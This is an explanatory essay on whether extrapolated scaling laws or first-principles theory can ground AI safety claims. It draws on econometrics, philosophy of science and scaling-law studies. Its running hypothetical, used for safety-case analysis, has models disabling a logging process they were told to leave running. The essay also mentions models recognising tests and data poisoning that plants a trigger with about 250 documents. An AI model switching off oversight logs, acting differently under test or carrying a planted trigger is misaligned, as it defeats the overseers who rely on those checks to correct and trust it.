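# Fitted Laws or First-Principles Theory as a Basis for AI Safety Claims

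## What must a fitted law or a theory deliver before it can support a safety claim?

Companies that build large AI models predict a good deal about a model before they train it. They train a series of small models, plot some measured quantity against size or the amount of computation, fit a curve called a scaling law, and extend it to the large model. Developers use scaling laws mainly to budget training runs, where a bad forecast wastes money. It is harder to determine whether the same method can support an argument that a model will be safe. Some people think a well-tested curve is good enough, since engineers in other fields rely on such curves every day. Others think nobody should trust a prediction about an untried kind of system without understanding the mechanism behind it.

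Suppose a developer lets a family of small language models work on simulated company servers, and a model sometimes switches off a logging process it has been told to leave running. Across the three largest runs, this happens twice as often with each tenfold increase in training compute (the arithmetic done in training), rising from 1 task in 320,000 to 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 80,000. The planned model will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest small run, and extending the curve gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer has to say in advance whether the rate will stay below 1 in 5,000.

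A statement of that kind is a safety claim, meaning a claim that a specified harm or failure stays below a stated level under stated conditions. The curve reaches 1 in 5,000 at 10,000 times the compute, and the planned run uses a tenth of that. Engineers call such a gap a margin when they deliberately leave it between the predicted limit and the point at which they permit a system to operate. The gap is reassuring only if the rate keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. If the rate began to grow fivefold with each tenfold increase just beyond the tested range, the planned model would switch off the log in 1 task in 640.

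The claim would normally be one part of a safety case, which is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the technique to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The evidence can be of several kinds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes empirical evidence, which comes from testing and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, from mechanistic evidence, which explains why a model behaves as it does. Its catalogue lists six core references for mechanistic evidence and more than two dozen for empirical evidence.

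### The standard scaling law

The formula that most later work starts from comes from a study of over 400 language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the results with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average prediction error that training reduces. For a language model, it measures how little probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, the level that the predicted loss approaches as N and D grow but never goes below. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the unpredictability of text, which even a perfect predictor could not eliminate. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra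 loss from training on a finite number of tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, the predicted loss is 2.39 for a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens, and 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The larger model needs about 1,000 times the compute, since compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens.

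Of these symbols, only N, D and L are measured in a training run. The five constants come from the fit, and E deserves particular suspicion. Nobody has trained an infinitely large model on infinite data, so E is whatever number makes the rest of the formula match, yet it makes up 87 per cent of the predicted loss of 1.94. The formula's shape is also a choice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) fitted a formula with one power-law term for model size, another for training steps and no irreducible term, so its predicted loss approaches zero as both grow.

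A fitted law also depends on smaller choices made during fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues chose a measure of misfit that largely disregards outliers, because other settings fit the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger runs badly. They also saw that the line of best achievable losses bends slightly, so projections from the smallest models differ from projections from larger ones. They left the bend out of the formula, which is reasonable when choosing a model size but more worrying when extending a safety argument by a factor of 1,000. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), which still uses the five-constant formula, keeps only the lowest-loss run for each pair of N and D before fitting. The resulting curve describes well-tuned training, so its forecast for the big run depends on that run being tuned equally well.

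### From Kepler to Newton, and the ground between

The scaling law is a fitted law, meaning a formula with a shape and constants chosen to match measurements, without a derivation of why it holds. A first-principles theory derives the same quantity from the known rules of the system. In deep learning, those rules are the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

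The usual example comes from astronomy. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler published rules for planetary motion, including that planets travel on ellipses and that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, positions calculated from these rules were sometimes off by a quarter of the Moon's width, and Isaac Newton knew of seven ways to calculate the orbits, all about equally accurate. Accuracy on the existing observations was therefore not enough to choose between them. Newton then proved that a body drawn to a centre by a force that weakens with the square of the distance moves on an ellipse or, if it goes fast enough, on a parabola or hyperbola. His account of the forces also explained why no planet follows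 an exact ellipse or retraces its own path, which is that the planets pull on the Sun and on each other.

Knowing a law's exceptions is especially valuable for a safety argument. Kepler's laws gave no indication of when they would fail, but Newton's theory explained the failures and eventually let astronomers calculate their size.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) classes scaling laws with simple empirical laws like Kepler's. It argues that a theory of training is on its way, but reports that no existing framework can robustly predict a scaling law's exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings. By that account, no theory yet derives those exponents the way Newton derived Kepler's laws.

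The contrast between fitted laws and theories is not sharp, though. Newton's theory contains measured constants, such as the strength of gravity, and the inverse-square force was first inferred from Kepler's rule about periods. Deriving results from the theory also did not prevent errors. For decades, the calculated rate at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns differed from the observed rate by a factor of two.

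Fitted laws also borrow from theory. Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into three terms: the error of a perfect predictor, the further error of the best model of size N, and the further error from training that model on limited data. The split is exact because it only adds and subtracts the same quantities. Mathematical results then suggest how the last two terms should shrink. For model size, the exponent is one half, proved for simple two-layer networks. For data, one half is the best to hope for from the training procedure. The measured exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. Theory therefore supplied the form of the formula but not accurate exponents, and the difference matters. When the model grows by a factor of about 32, the model-size term shrinks 5.6-fold with an exponent of one half, but 3.2-fold with the measured exponent.

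### Which changes a relation survives

If there is no sharp line between fitted laws and theories, we cannot use the label to decide how far to trust a prediction. Economists faced this problem early because they have to advise governments using patterns in past data, and government policy then changes those patterns.

*The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 1944) uses a car to explain autonomy, the property of a relation that stays the same when other parts of the system change. Autonomy is now more commonly called invariance. If you record a car's maximum speed at each position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road, you get a very accurate relation, good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But the relation doesn't explain the car's inner mechanism, and it can stop holding if any working part changes. Haavelmo described such a relation as having little autonomy. The laws of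 thermodynamics and friction have much more, because each describes one part of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of the structures the system might plausibly take. Whether it lasts in practice depends on which changes occur. For example, a chart of a car's speed at each pedal position will stay accurate for years if the road stays flat and nobody alters the engine.

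He also saw why fragile relations are hard to spot. A factor with a large potential influence can show almost none in the data because it hardly varied there. The analyst drops the factor because a simpler relation fits just as well, and that relation may then fail when the factor changes. In the logging example, the ability to recognise a test might be such a factor. If it were close to absent in every small model and present in the large one, no statistical test on the small runs would reveal its importance.

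A scaling law can depend on a training choice that was held fixed in the runs used to fit it. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) in all their runs. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run and arrived at a different rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Other changes have had less effect. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance on web text and on computer code, provided that training did not repeat its data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) refitted the formula to diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage in steps. The exponents were similar, but the best split of a fixed amount of compute used 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than the earlier fit prescribes, with a correspondingly smaller model.

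The problem is sharper when people act on the fitted relation itself. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticized models that forecast the economy well and that economists then used to compare government policies. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for employment and output to be high when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, sellers see their own prices but cannot tell at once whether a rise reflects demand for their goods or general inflation. They produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected.

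Suppose output rises half a per cent above trend for each percentage point of surprise inflation. Where people expect 2 per cent, years with 4 per cent inflation show output 1 per cent above trend, and an economist who plots past output against inflation finds a stable relation. The government then decides to run 4 per cent inflation permanently. People come to expect 4 per cent, so the surprise is zero and the extra output disappears. The economist's measurements were correct, but the relation held only while expectations stayed fixed, and the policy changed them.

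Lucas concluded that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies. He thought economists could still estimate how behaviour changes with a government's policy rule if the government follows a known and stable one, though this is harder.

How much of this argument applies to AI is debatable, since it depends on people who plan around what they expect, and a language model may not do this. A weaker version still applies. If a developer measures the logging behaviour and then trains the next model against the same test, the training changes the process that produced the curve. The old data points no longer describe that process, even if they fit the curve closely.

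The philosopher James Woodward later turned these ideas into a general account of explanation. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) defines an intervention, roughly, as a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. A relation explains something if it continues to hold under some range of interventions. Barometer readings predict storms well but do not explain them, because turning the dial does not bring on a storm. An equation for plant height in terms of water and fertiliser can pass this test for modest amounts of each, but it fails if someone heats the plant to 1,000 °C. Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, also fails at distances so short that quantum effects take over, and Woodward holds that the law and the plant equation differ only in degree.

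He also shows that two sets of equations can imply exactly the same statistics for every measured variable and still predict different results when somebody intervenes. A good fit therefore cannot establish which set predicts the intervention correctly. That requires intervening, or knowing the mechanism from another source.

A regime is a range of conditions in which the same mechanism dominates and the same law applies. At a regime change, or break, a different mechanism takes over and the old law fails. Sometimes a single number marks where this happens. Simon and colleagues give the example of fluid in a pipe, where the Reynolds number, calculated from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, determines whether the flow is smooth or turbulent. An engineer can use this number to predict the type of flow without being able to solve for the turbulent motion.

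Woodward allows people to use a relation to explain things within its range even if they do not know where the range ends. A developer making a safety claim needs to know whether the planned run lies within that range. A fitted law therefore needs a stated application domain, the range of conditions within which people may use it, and some reason to believe that the stated limits are correct. A theory needs the same for its approximations. A curve that has held up under deliberate changes of data, architecture and training method may well deserve more trust than a derivation that rests on an unchecked assumption.

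### Three gaps

For the developer with the logging problem, the relation has to hold across three gaps.

Findings from small models may not hold for a much larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of laboratory simulations of earthquakes, which can fail to scale up because processes they leave out become important at full scale. Extrapolating a fitted law assumes that no such process appears between the largest model tested and the target model. A theory could in principle show that none does, or show the scale at which one begins.

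The conditions gap is the difference between the situations the developer tested and those the model will meet in use. It remains even if the developer tests the large model directly. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that safety regulation works only where a causal theory connects test results to later performance. If a car withstands a crash at 50 km/h, Newton's second law gives a reason to expect that it will withstand slower ones, because gentler deceleration means less force. They find no comparable theory for deep learning. They give the example of a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In a small test set, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A model that refuses only requests containing that word gets a perfect score, but it then answers a request for bomb-making instructions that doesn't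 use the word.

Their conclusion that no benchmark of any size can at present show how a model will behave in future seems too strong. A large random sample of real use supports a statistical estimate about further use of the same kind, even without a theory of the mechanism. Their own second example, drug doses in proportion to body weight, is closer to a fitted law like Kepler's than to a theory like Newton's, and they accept that regulators approve drugs with side effects that nobody can explain. Their argument applies when use drifts away from what the developer sampled, or when users search for phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards. The crash test also has an advantage over the developer's evidence, because engineers reason from a severe test to milder cases, while the developer reasons from small models to a much larger one.

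The harm gap is the gap between the quantity measured and the harm people care about. The scaling law predicts loss. A fall from 2.39 to 1.94 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token rises, on a geometric average, from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 7. The formula does not predict whether a model will switch off a log, and even a perfect derivation of the loss would not change that. The developer therefore fitted a separate curve to the behaviour itself, which narrows the gap but does not close it. At ten million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means a thousand disabled logs a day, but the damage depends on what else protects the servers and what the model does once the log is off.

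### A theory of training and the study of one finished model

"Understanding the mechanism" can refer to a theory of training or to mechanistic interpretability. A theory of training uses the architecture, data, objective and learning rule to predict what training will produce, ideally before the run starts. Mechanistic interpretability examines the internal parts of one finished model to work out how it computes its answers. Simon and colleagues compare the theory of training to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other.

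Interpretability and a theory of training address different gaps. Interpretability cannot be applied to a model that does not exist yet, so by itself it offers the developer little before the large run. After the run, it might show whether the model leaves the log alone for a reason that would also hold on real servers or only because of a quirk of the simulated ones, which would be evidence about the conditions gap. A theory of training addresses the scale gap directly. But the kind that Simon and colleagues see emerging describes coarse aggregate statistics, and its priority is to predict average behaviour accurately rather than to give guarantees about the worst case. The developer needs to predict something that happens once in 10,000 tasks, and a theory can predict an average exactly while its prediction for a rate that small is off by a factor of ten.

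## How well have extrapolated scaling laws predicted larger models?

The developer in the logging example wants to extend a curve by a factor of 1,000 in compute. Some earlier forecasts over that range were very accurate. Forecasts of training loss have the best record. Forecasts of performance on particular tasks have been much less consistent, and most of the evidence concerns useful skills, with little on harmful behaviour.

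### Forecasts that came true

The best-known success dates from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company's engineers predicted the final loss of GPT-4, then its largest language model. They fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained in the same way. C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. None of the small models used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The engineers made the forecast shortly after the big run began, without looking at any of its results, and the final loss landed very close to the curve. They measured it on the company's own computer code, which they had kept out of the training data.

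The engineers also forecast a skill, GPT-4's ability to solve the Python programming problems in HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The engineers averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and found that it followed a power law in compute. This time the small models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, the same gap in compute that the logging developer faces. The engineers set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded their predictions before training ended. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

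The result is impressive, but the coding law covers only problems that every model in the series solves at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a pass rate can't be estimated when the rate is too low to measure. This restriction matters for safety because many safety claims are about events that small models hardly ever produce. To see even ten disabled logs at a rate of 1 in 320,000, the developer has to run about 3.2 million tasks.

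OpenAI had the resources to tune its small models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how the amount of tuning affects extrapolation. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. At each size they tried many configurations of the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, and kept the best results. With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, there was too much noise to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

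This happens because small models are much more sensitive to their settings. Among the 4-million-parameter models, 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million parameters. If you pick four configurations at random, the chance that at least one gets that close is therefore about 28 per cent for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger one. A curve through the best of four runs at each size reflects both the effect of size and luck in the search.

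Other refinements improved the predictions, though the law was recognisable without them. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate during training cut it by 98 per cent. The result is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, since a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single GPU. But the extrapolation is modest, since the test models were only eight times larger than the largest ones used in the fit. That means about 60 times the compute if the training data grow in proportion.

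### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Developers now spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining (the initial training on text) in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. Performance at this stage is usually the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 1, so a curve that rises without limit must eventually be wrong.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve instead:

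R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then let the run continue to 100,000. The later results followed the predicted curve closely. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated successfully to 45,000.

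These forecasts are less ambitious than OpenAI's because they extend a run already under way by a factor of two or three, and the test problems come from the same collection as the training problems. They help a developer decide whether to continue a run. They do not show that reinforcement learning on a small model predicts the outcome on a large one, and Khatri and colleagues list laws that span model sizes as future work. The forecasts matched the results best for stable training methods, and some of the variants the researchers tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

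A later experiment shows that a good fit can reveal little about the ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps. Both formulas explained over 99 per cent of the variation on average, and they were often nearly indistinguishable.

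The researchers then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The one also trained on code levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Neither formula was better for both models, and the first 200 steps could not have shown which to use. Forecasts were generally reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning tests. If a developer argued that some dangerous skill would level off below a worrying threshold, the argument would depend on the part of the curve that these data do not settle.

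### Poorly made fits

Extrapolations have failed for four kinds of reason: the law was fitted badly, it described the wrong quantity, conditions changed, or the trend really did break. Better practice has helped most with bad fits, and the most expensive example is also the best understood.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported in 2020 that the best model size for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. The gap between the two predictions widens quickly as compute grows. For 1,000 times the compute, the 2020 rule gives a model about 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times more data, while the 2022 rule gives a model about 32 times larger trained on about 32 times more data.

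Developers followed the earlier rule for a while and built very large models with comparatively little data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts that at about 1 token per parameter, whereas the later rule recommends 20. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and also beat a model with 530 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it scored 67.5 per cent, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

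The formula from the previous section predicts a loss of about 1.99 both for Gopher and for a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens, which would have needed less than a third of Gopher's training compute. The smaller model would also have been cheaper to run. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) describes "vast amounts of compute (plus emissions and finances) being used inefficiently".

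The learning-rate schedule was only a minor factor in the disagreement, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected it was the explanation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 experiment and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. They first tried to reproduce an exponent of 0.88, the 2020 study's result before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows.

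| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.835 |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Leaving it out of the count understates the computation by roughly 10 per cent in the larger models but by roughly 90 per cent in the smallest. In the 2020 setup, the warm-up, an opening period in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens. Some small models should have finished training by then, so they needed extra data to get through it. The batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment of the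 parameters, was also too large for small models, so with a fixed budget they got only a few hundred adjustments.

All three mistakes mainly affect small models, which are the ones people extrapolate from, and none of them makes the fit look bad. The copy of the 2020 setup gave a straight line that explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the best model size, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.85 for its slope. The corrected setup explained 99.7 per cent. This kind of confidence interval reflects the scatter of the points around the line, but not an error that shifts all the points systematically.

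Pearce and Song reached part of the same diagnosis more simply. The 2020 study left the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers the model can process, out of its parameter counts. This table holds a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can hold most of a small model's. Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to exclude these parameters, then used it to generate artificial results for models of up to 1.58 billion parameters, the range used in 2020. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. The true relation in that range was a bent curve, and the power law only approximated it locally.

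Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They did not examine the warm-up, and Porian and colleagues think this is why Pearce and Song's explanation accounts for 0.73 but not for the original 0.88.

Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and found that all six gave reasonable scaling laws for the loss. This is compatible with the other results because loss changes slowly around the best model size, so a law can predict loss well and still estimate the best size poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that differ by only 3 per cent.

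Neither explanation required a theory of why loss follows a power law. The researchers needed careful accounting, better tuning and some algebra. This supports the use of fitted laws, but the 2022 rule came two years after the first one, and the explanation for the difference took another two years. In the meantime, companies trained several of the world's largest models according to the wrong rule.

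The shape of the formula can also be at fault. Hoffmann and colleagues add one term for model size to another for data, which implies that the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on two large sets of training runs and found that it is not quite true. Increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects combined. They proposed

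L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

When k equals 1, this is the old formula. Any other value lets model size and data interact.

On their own set of runs, the extra exponent reduced the average error from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent for models larger than any in the fit and trained on more data. A 5 per cent error matters because, at a loss of 1.94, it comes to 0.10, more than a fifth of the improvement that the old formula predicts from a 1,000-fold increase in compute. On the other set, which a different group published, the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent. The comparisons rest on only three large runs in the first set and seven in the second, so it is too early to say how general the improvement is.

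Within the range of the fit, the two formulas are hard to tell apart. The old one explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in Videau and colleagues' runs, and the new one explained 99.8 per cent. But as compute grows, the formulas give increasingly different recommendations for the number of tokens per parameter, which differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest current models.

Predictions about which of two architectures will do better at larger sizes can depend on the irreducible loss, a constant that nobody can measure. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which differ in where they place the layers that keep the model's internal numbers in a stable range. When they gave each version its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed, putting the older version ahead at sizes beyond any they had tested.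 When they assumed that both had the same irreducible loss, the newer version stayed ahead. They preferred the newer version, partly because it did better near the sizes they had tested and partly because it was easier to tune.

Better practice has largely eliminated the errors in predicting pretraining loss that misled developers in 2020. Researchers now know to count all the computation, tune at every model size and hold out some larger runs to test the predictions. They still have to choose a formula, and formulas that fit the data almost equally well can give very different predictions at larger scales.

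### Predicting the wrong quantity

Researchers often try to predict capability from loss with a second fitted law, which converts loss into a score on a downstream task, a test of what a model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study that had done this for 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly and stayed close to the expected curve on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to judge or showed no trend.

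The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, and another collection would give a different figure. But the tasks and training datasets were standard. A new task seems more likely than not to depart from a smooth curve, at least with models and methods like these. The average over many tasks often does look smooth, but that gives little support to a safety claim about one of them.

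A more hopeful finding is that two models trained on the same data tend to have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). They checked it with their two versions of the transformer on several simple tests, including school science questions, and the results for both followed the same trend.

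This is consistent with the 39 per cent. A researcher can use the correspondence to compare two ways of building a model by checking which reaches a given loss with less compute, but cannot use it to predict what capabilities will come with a loss that no model has yet reached. For the logging developer, it would mean that a training method that needs less compute probably has no special effect on skills at a given loss. It would not let the developer predict the planned model's skills, and neither experiment tested whether harmful tendencies follow the same pattern.

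Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how much error comes from using loss to predict task accuracy. They fitted a standard S-shaped law for each of 66 tasks and gave it the model's true later loss, which a real forecaster would not have. Its accuracy predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. They then trained a small neural network to make the same predictions, using the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens and its scores so far, instead of the average loss. The network's average error was 1.99 points. A version that received only the average loss did worse, so averaging evidently discards useful information.

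The network is an extreme case of a fitted law, with 19.5 million adjustable numbers and no formula that a person could interpret. It also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes contained 77.6 per cent. This is good performance by the standards of the field. But the network needs data from the first fifth of a training run before it can predict the rest, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to start. Its average error of two percentage points is also far too large for the logging claim, which concerns a rate of 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 per cent, a hundred times smaller.

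A law that accurately predicts a model's average success rate can even get the direction of change wrong for rare outcomes. Cheng and colleagues tested models before and after reinforcement learning, counting how many problems they solved on the first try and how many at least once in 1,024 tries. Most often, particularly in mathematics, the first number went up and the second went down. Training had made the models better at problems they could often solve and worse at some they solved only occasionally. On one planning task, where the original model rarely succeeded, both numbers rose.

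An extrapolation can also go wrong because the wrong quantity is on the horizontal axis. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants harmful documents in a model's training data, for example to make the model misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough for every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A safety argument that assumed the attacker must control a fixed share of the data would have wrongly implied that the attack gets harder as datasets grow.

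Extra pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning, even though it lowers the pretraining loss. Developers often train small models for much longer than the 2022 rule suggests, because this makes them better without making them more expensive to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a model with 1 billion parameters, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same further training to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests. This result does not contradict the scaling law for pretraining loss, which describes the model before the further training that produces the version people use.

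Developers can make better predictions if they know what to measure. They can fit the law to the finished model instead of the pretrained one, or to the number of poisoned documents instead of their share of the training data. But in both cases, someone first had to run an experiment that varied the right factor, and the old law's close fit gave no reason to run one.

### Changed conditions

A law can also be accurate in the setting where it was fitted and wrong in one that looks almost the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies that had ten tasks in common and overlapped in their training data. The trends clearly differed on three of the tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the model architecture and the number of answers offered for each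 question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in one study but not in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to show it.

Even the text used to measure loss can change which training dataset looks better. On a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one web dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code, although the models and their test scores were the same.

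The correspondence between loss and capability has the same weakness, because it holds only while the training data stay fixed. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend small experiments for improving the model but warn that such experiments are much less informative about changes to the data. This is a serious restriction because developers often change their data.

Fitted laws are also less accurate on new kinds of model. Hu and colleagues tested their S-shaped laws on model families not used in the fit, including one that was not a pure transformer. The errors were around four times larger than on new runs of the families used in the fit. Formulas with an extra term for a break in the curve did no better in this respect. The neural network did better, probably because it had the early part of each new run to learn from.

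In reinforcement learning, a change to the training setup can move the performance ceiling itself. Khatri and colleagues found that the software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains the model round numbers slightly differently. When they used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52 to 61 per cent of problems solved. Repeated runs of the same method differed by only about 2 points, so this is a large effect for a seemingly minor technical change.

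The researchers combined the precise arithmetic with several other improvements and then removed it. Removing it now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the precise arithmetic still improved the larger model's results. Someone who had tested only the smaller model could reasonably have concluded that it was unimportant. This is a good example of Haavelmo's hidden factor, an influence that barely shows in the data until conditions change.

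Developers can reduce these failures by refitting after each change and treating an old law as a guess until it has passed a test in the new setting. This works when testing the new setting takes little compute. It is less useful for a frontier model that combines new data, a new architecture and a new training method, because the small runs must include all of these changes, and some may behave differently at small scale.

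### True breaks

A trend can change direction even when the fit is sound, the quantity is the right one and the conditions are constant. Some tasks show inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet, given the odds, in cases where the result went against the odds. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, apparently because they judged the decision by how it turned out. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but OpenAI found that it reversed the decline. Researchers call a fall followed by a rise U-shaped scaling.

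The opposite pattern is the worrying one for safety, because a harmful behaviour might become rarer across a series of small models and then more common in a large one. The evidence from Hindsight Neglect shows that a trend can reverse after holding steady over several models, though not that this happens with harmful behaviour.

The best-known dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size and then improve quickly. If this is common, tests on small models may not show what a large model can do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some of these jumps result from how researchers score the tasks.

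Suppose, for example, that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As models grow, the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. If the tokens are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1 to 0.6, 2.8, 11 and 35 per cent. On a graph, that share seems to stay near zero and then jump, even though accuracy per token improved by the same amount each time. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself, which is one way to make such gradual progress visible.

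The reply explains some jumps but not all. Lourie, Hu and Cho point to later work in which certain breakthroughs remain even with a more suitable metric. A smoother metric also doesn't make a jump harmless. If the harm happens only when a model gets every step right, the sudden curve describes the harm. The smooth curve can give a warning if somebody knows how to convert it into the sudden one.

If disabling the log takes five separate steps and a small model succeeds at each 10 per cent of the time, it completes all five about once in 100,000 tasks, assuming the steps are independent. If a larger model succeeds at each step 20 per cent of the time, the rate rises to 1 in 3,125, which is over the developer's limit of 1 in 5,000. Measuring the individual steps takes a few hundred trials instead of millions, so the developer could anticipate the increase. But the calculation assumes that the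 larger model still needs the same five steps, and the rate would be 1 in 25 if it needed only two, each with a 20 per cent success rate.

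## Can small runs reveal that a trend is about to break?

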